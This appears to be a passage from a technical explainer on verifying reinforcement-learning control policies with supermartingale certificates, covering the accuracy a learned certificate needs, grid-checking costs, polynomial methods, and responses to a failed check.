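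A learned value function would have to be very accurate. If the expected wait is at most 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the theory guarantees an average decrease of at least 0.0037 per step, while values can be as high as 100. An error of 0.0019 in the wrong direction at both ends of a step could cancel this decrease. The inequality must also hold at every point of a continuous region, not only at sampled ones. Dividing the region into cells is a simple way to check this, but with 100 divisions per axis, two dimensions give 10,000 cells and the six joints of a robot arm give a trillion.

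Exact algebra can replace the cells for some systems. The 2024 method finds a policy and a certificate together when the policy, the certificate and the average next value are all polynomials. In a one-dimensional example, its policy halves the robot's distance from the origin at each step, apart from a small random disturbance. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends the approach to satisfaction probabilities below one, and its algorithm is also for polynomial systems. A greedy Q-network switches abruptly between actions and is not a polynomial policy, so these algorithms would normally replace the network instead of checking it.

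A failed check identifies states where W does not decrease enough, but the cause may be either W or the policy. The designer can first fit a new W with extra training points around those states. If the check keeps failing in the same region, simulated runs from there may show whether the policy needs retraining. A shield can exclude the region only if every state outside it has an action that is certain not to enter the region, and the shielded policy then needs a new certificate.
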